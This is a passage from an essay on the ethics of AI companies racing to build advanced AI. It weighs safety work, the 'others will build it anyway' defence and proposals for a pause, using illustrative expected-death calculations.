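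Some critics think that safety work can make matters worse. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher and make her fall deadlier. Similarly, safety measures might let companies build more powerful systems that fail on a larger scale.

The argument depends on the certainty that she will fall, which developers deny for AI. But a weaker version needs no certainty. Suppose that safety work halves the chance of a failure from 10 to 5 per cent, and that the company then feels free to build a system whose failure would kill 100 million people instead of one million:

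- Before: a 10 per cent chance × 1 million deaths = 100,000 deaths on average
- After: a 5 per cent chance × 100 million deaths = 5 million deaths on average

Each precaution works, yet the danger is fifty times as great. So a developer that spends heavily on safety has not necessarily taken due care. It must also count the danger from whatever its confidence in that safety work leads it to build.

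Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts that anyone will know how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei answers that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

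### "Others will build it anyway"

This answer is a version of the developers' most common defence, which is that if AI is coming whatever any one company does, a careful company might as well be among those that build it. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* quotes a 2023 post in which OpenAI's leaders wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation" of superintelligence. Häggström thinks such beliefs help explain why the companies race, but he denies that an explanation is automatically an excuse.

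A soldier who murders a prisoner cannot excuse himself by saying that his comrade would have done it. Unintended risk is different, because what others would do affects how much danger the agent adds or removes.

Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe if Company A stays out of AI. It joins, its safety methods spread, and the total risk falls to 4 per cent. Company B enters a field where the risk is already 4 per cent. Its speed leads competitors to shorten their tests, and the total rises to 5 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each percentage point stands for 80 million deaths on average:

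| | Total risk without the company | Total risk with it | Change in deaths on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5% | 4% | 80 million fewer |
| Company B | 4% | 5% | 80 million more |

Both companies can truthfully say that others would have built AI without them. But only Company A resembles the surgeon who replaces a large risk with a smaller one, even if its own model is the most likely cause of the remaining danger. The people Company A endangers were already in danger, unlike people in a neutral country who face fallout from a war that would not otherwise have affected them. They still have not consented to Company A's actions, but those actions are much easier to justify to them.

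Anthropic claims to be like Company A. Amodei writes that the company could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, by starting a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. There is some public evidence for this kind of influence. Soon after Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, Altman said OpenAI would give them access too.

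But Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads its competitors into two races, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence, and he thinks the best practices are still far from adequate. The industry's growth gives this worry some support. As Häggström tells it, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each group thought another developer would make the world safer.

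Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the company has to rely on a judgement of its own effect on the risk, and it has an interest in judging that effect favourably. Modest doubt could change the answer. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the total risk by one percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by two. It is more likely to help than to harm, but on average it adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, or 16 million expected deaths.

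The defence that others will build AI anyway also weakens the other half of the developers' case, because those others will probably discover the cures too. A company that uses this argument can count only the difference it makes, such as cures that arrive a year sooner or systems that are a little safer, as its reason for taking part. If its participation would not change the date, the benefits or the risk, it has no proportionate reason to put anyone in danger, even if it has a commercial reason to take part.

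Two careful companies may also create a danger together that neither seems to create alone. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent if neither builds advanced AI, 5 per cent if only one does, and 4 per cent if both do, because each checks the other's work. Each company stays because withdrawing alone would raise the risk from 4 to 5 per cent. But together they have raised it from 1 to 4 per cent, so they would be wrong to infer that they need not try to withdraw together.

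A company in this position should want an enforceable agreement under which both stop, and should stop if its competitor does. Amodei supports part of this, since he wants governments to be able to block training and releases that pose unacceptable risks. But he opposes a general pause, partly because AI has great benefits, and that reason does not depend on what competitors would do. To the extent that he relies on it, he has to justify the added risk of building AI now rather than waiting, which in this example is the rise from 1 to 4 per cent.
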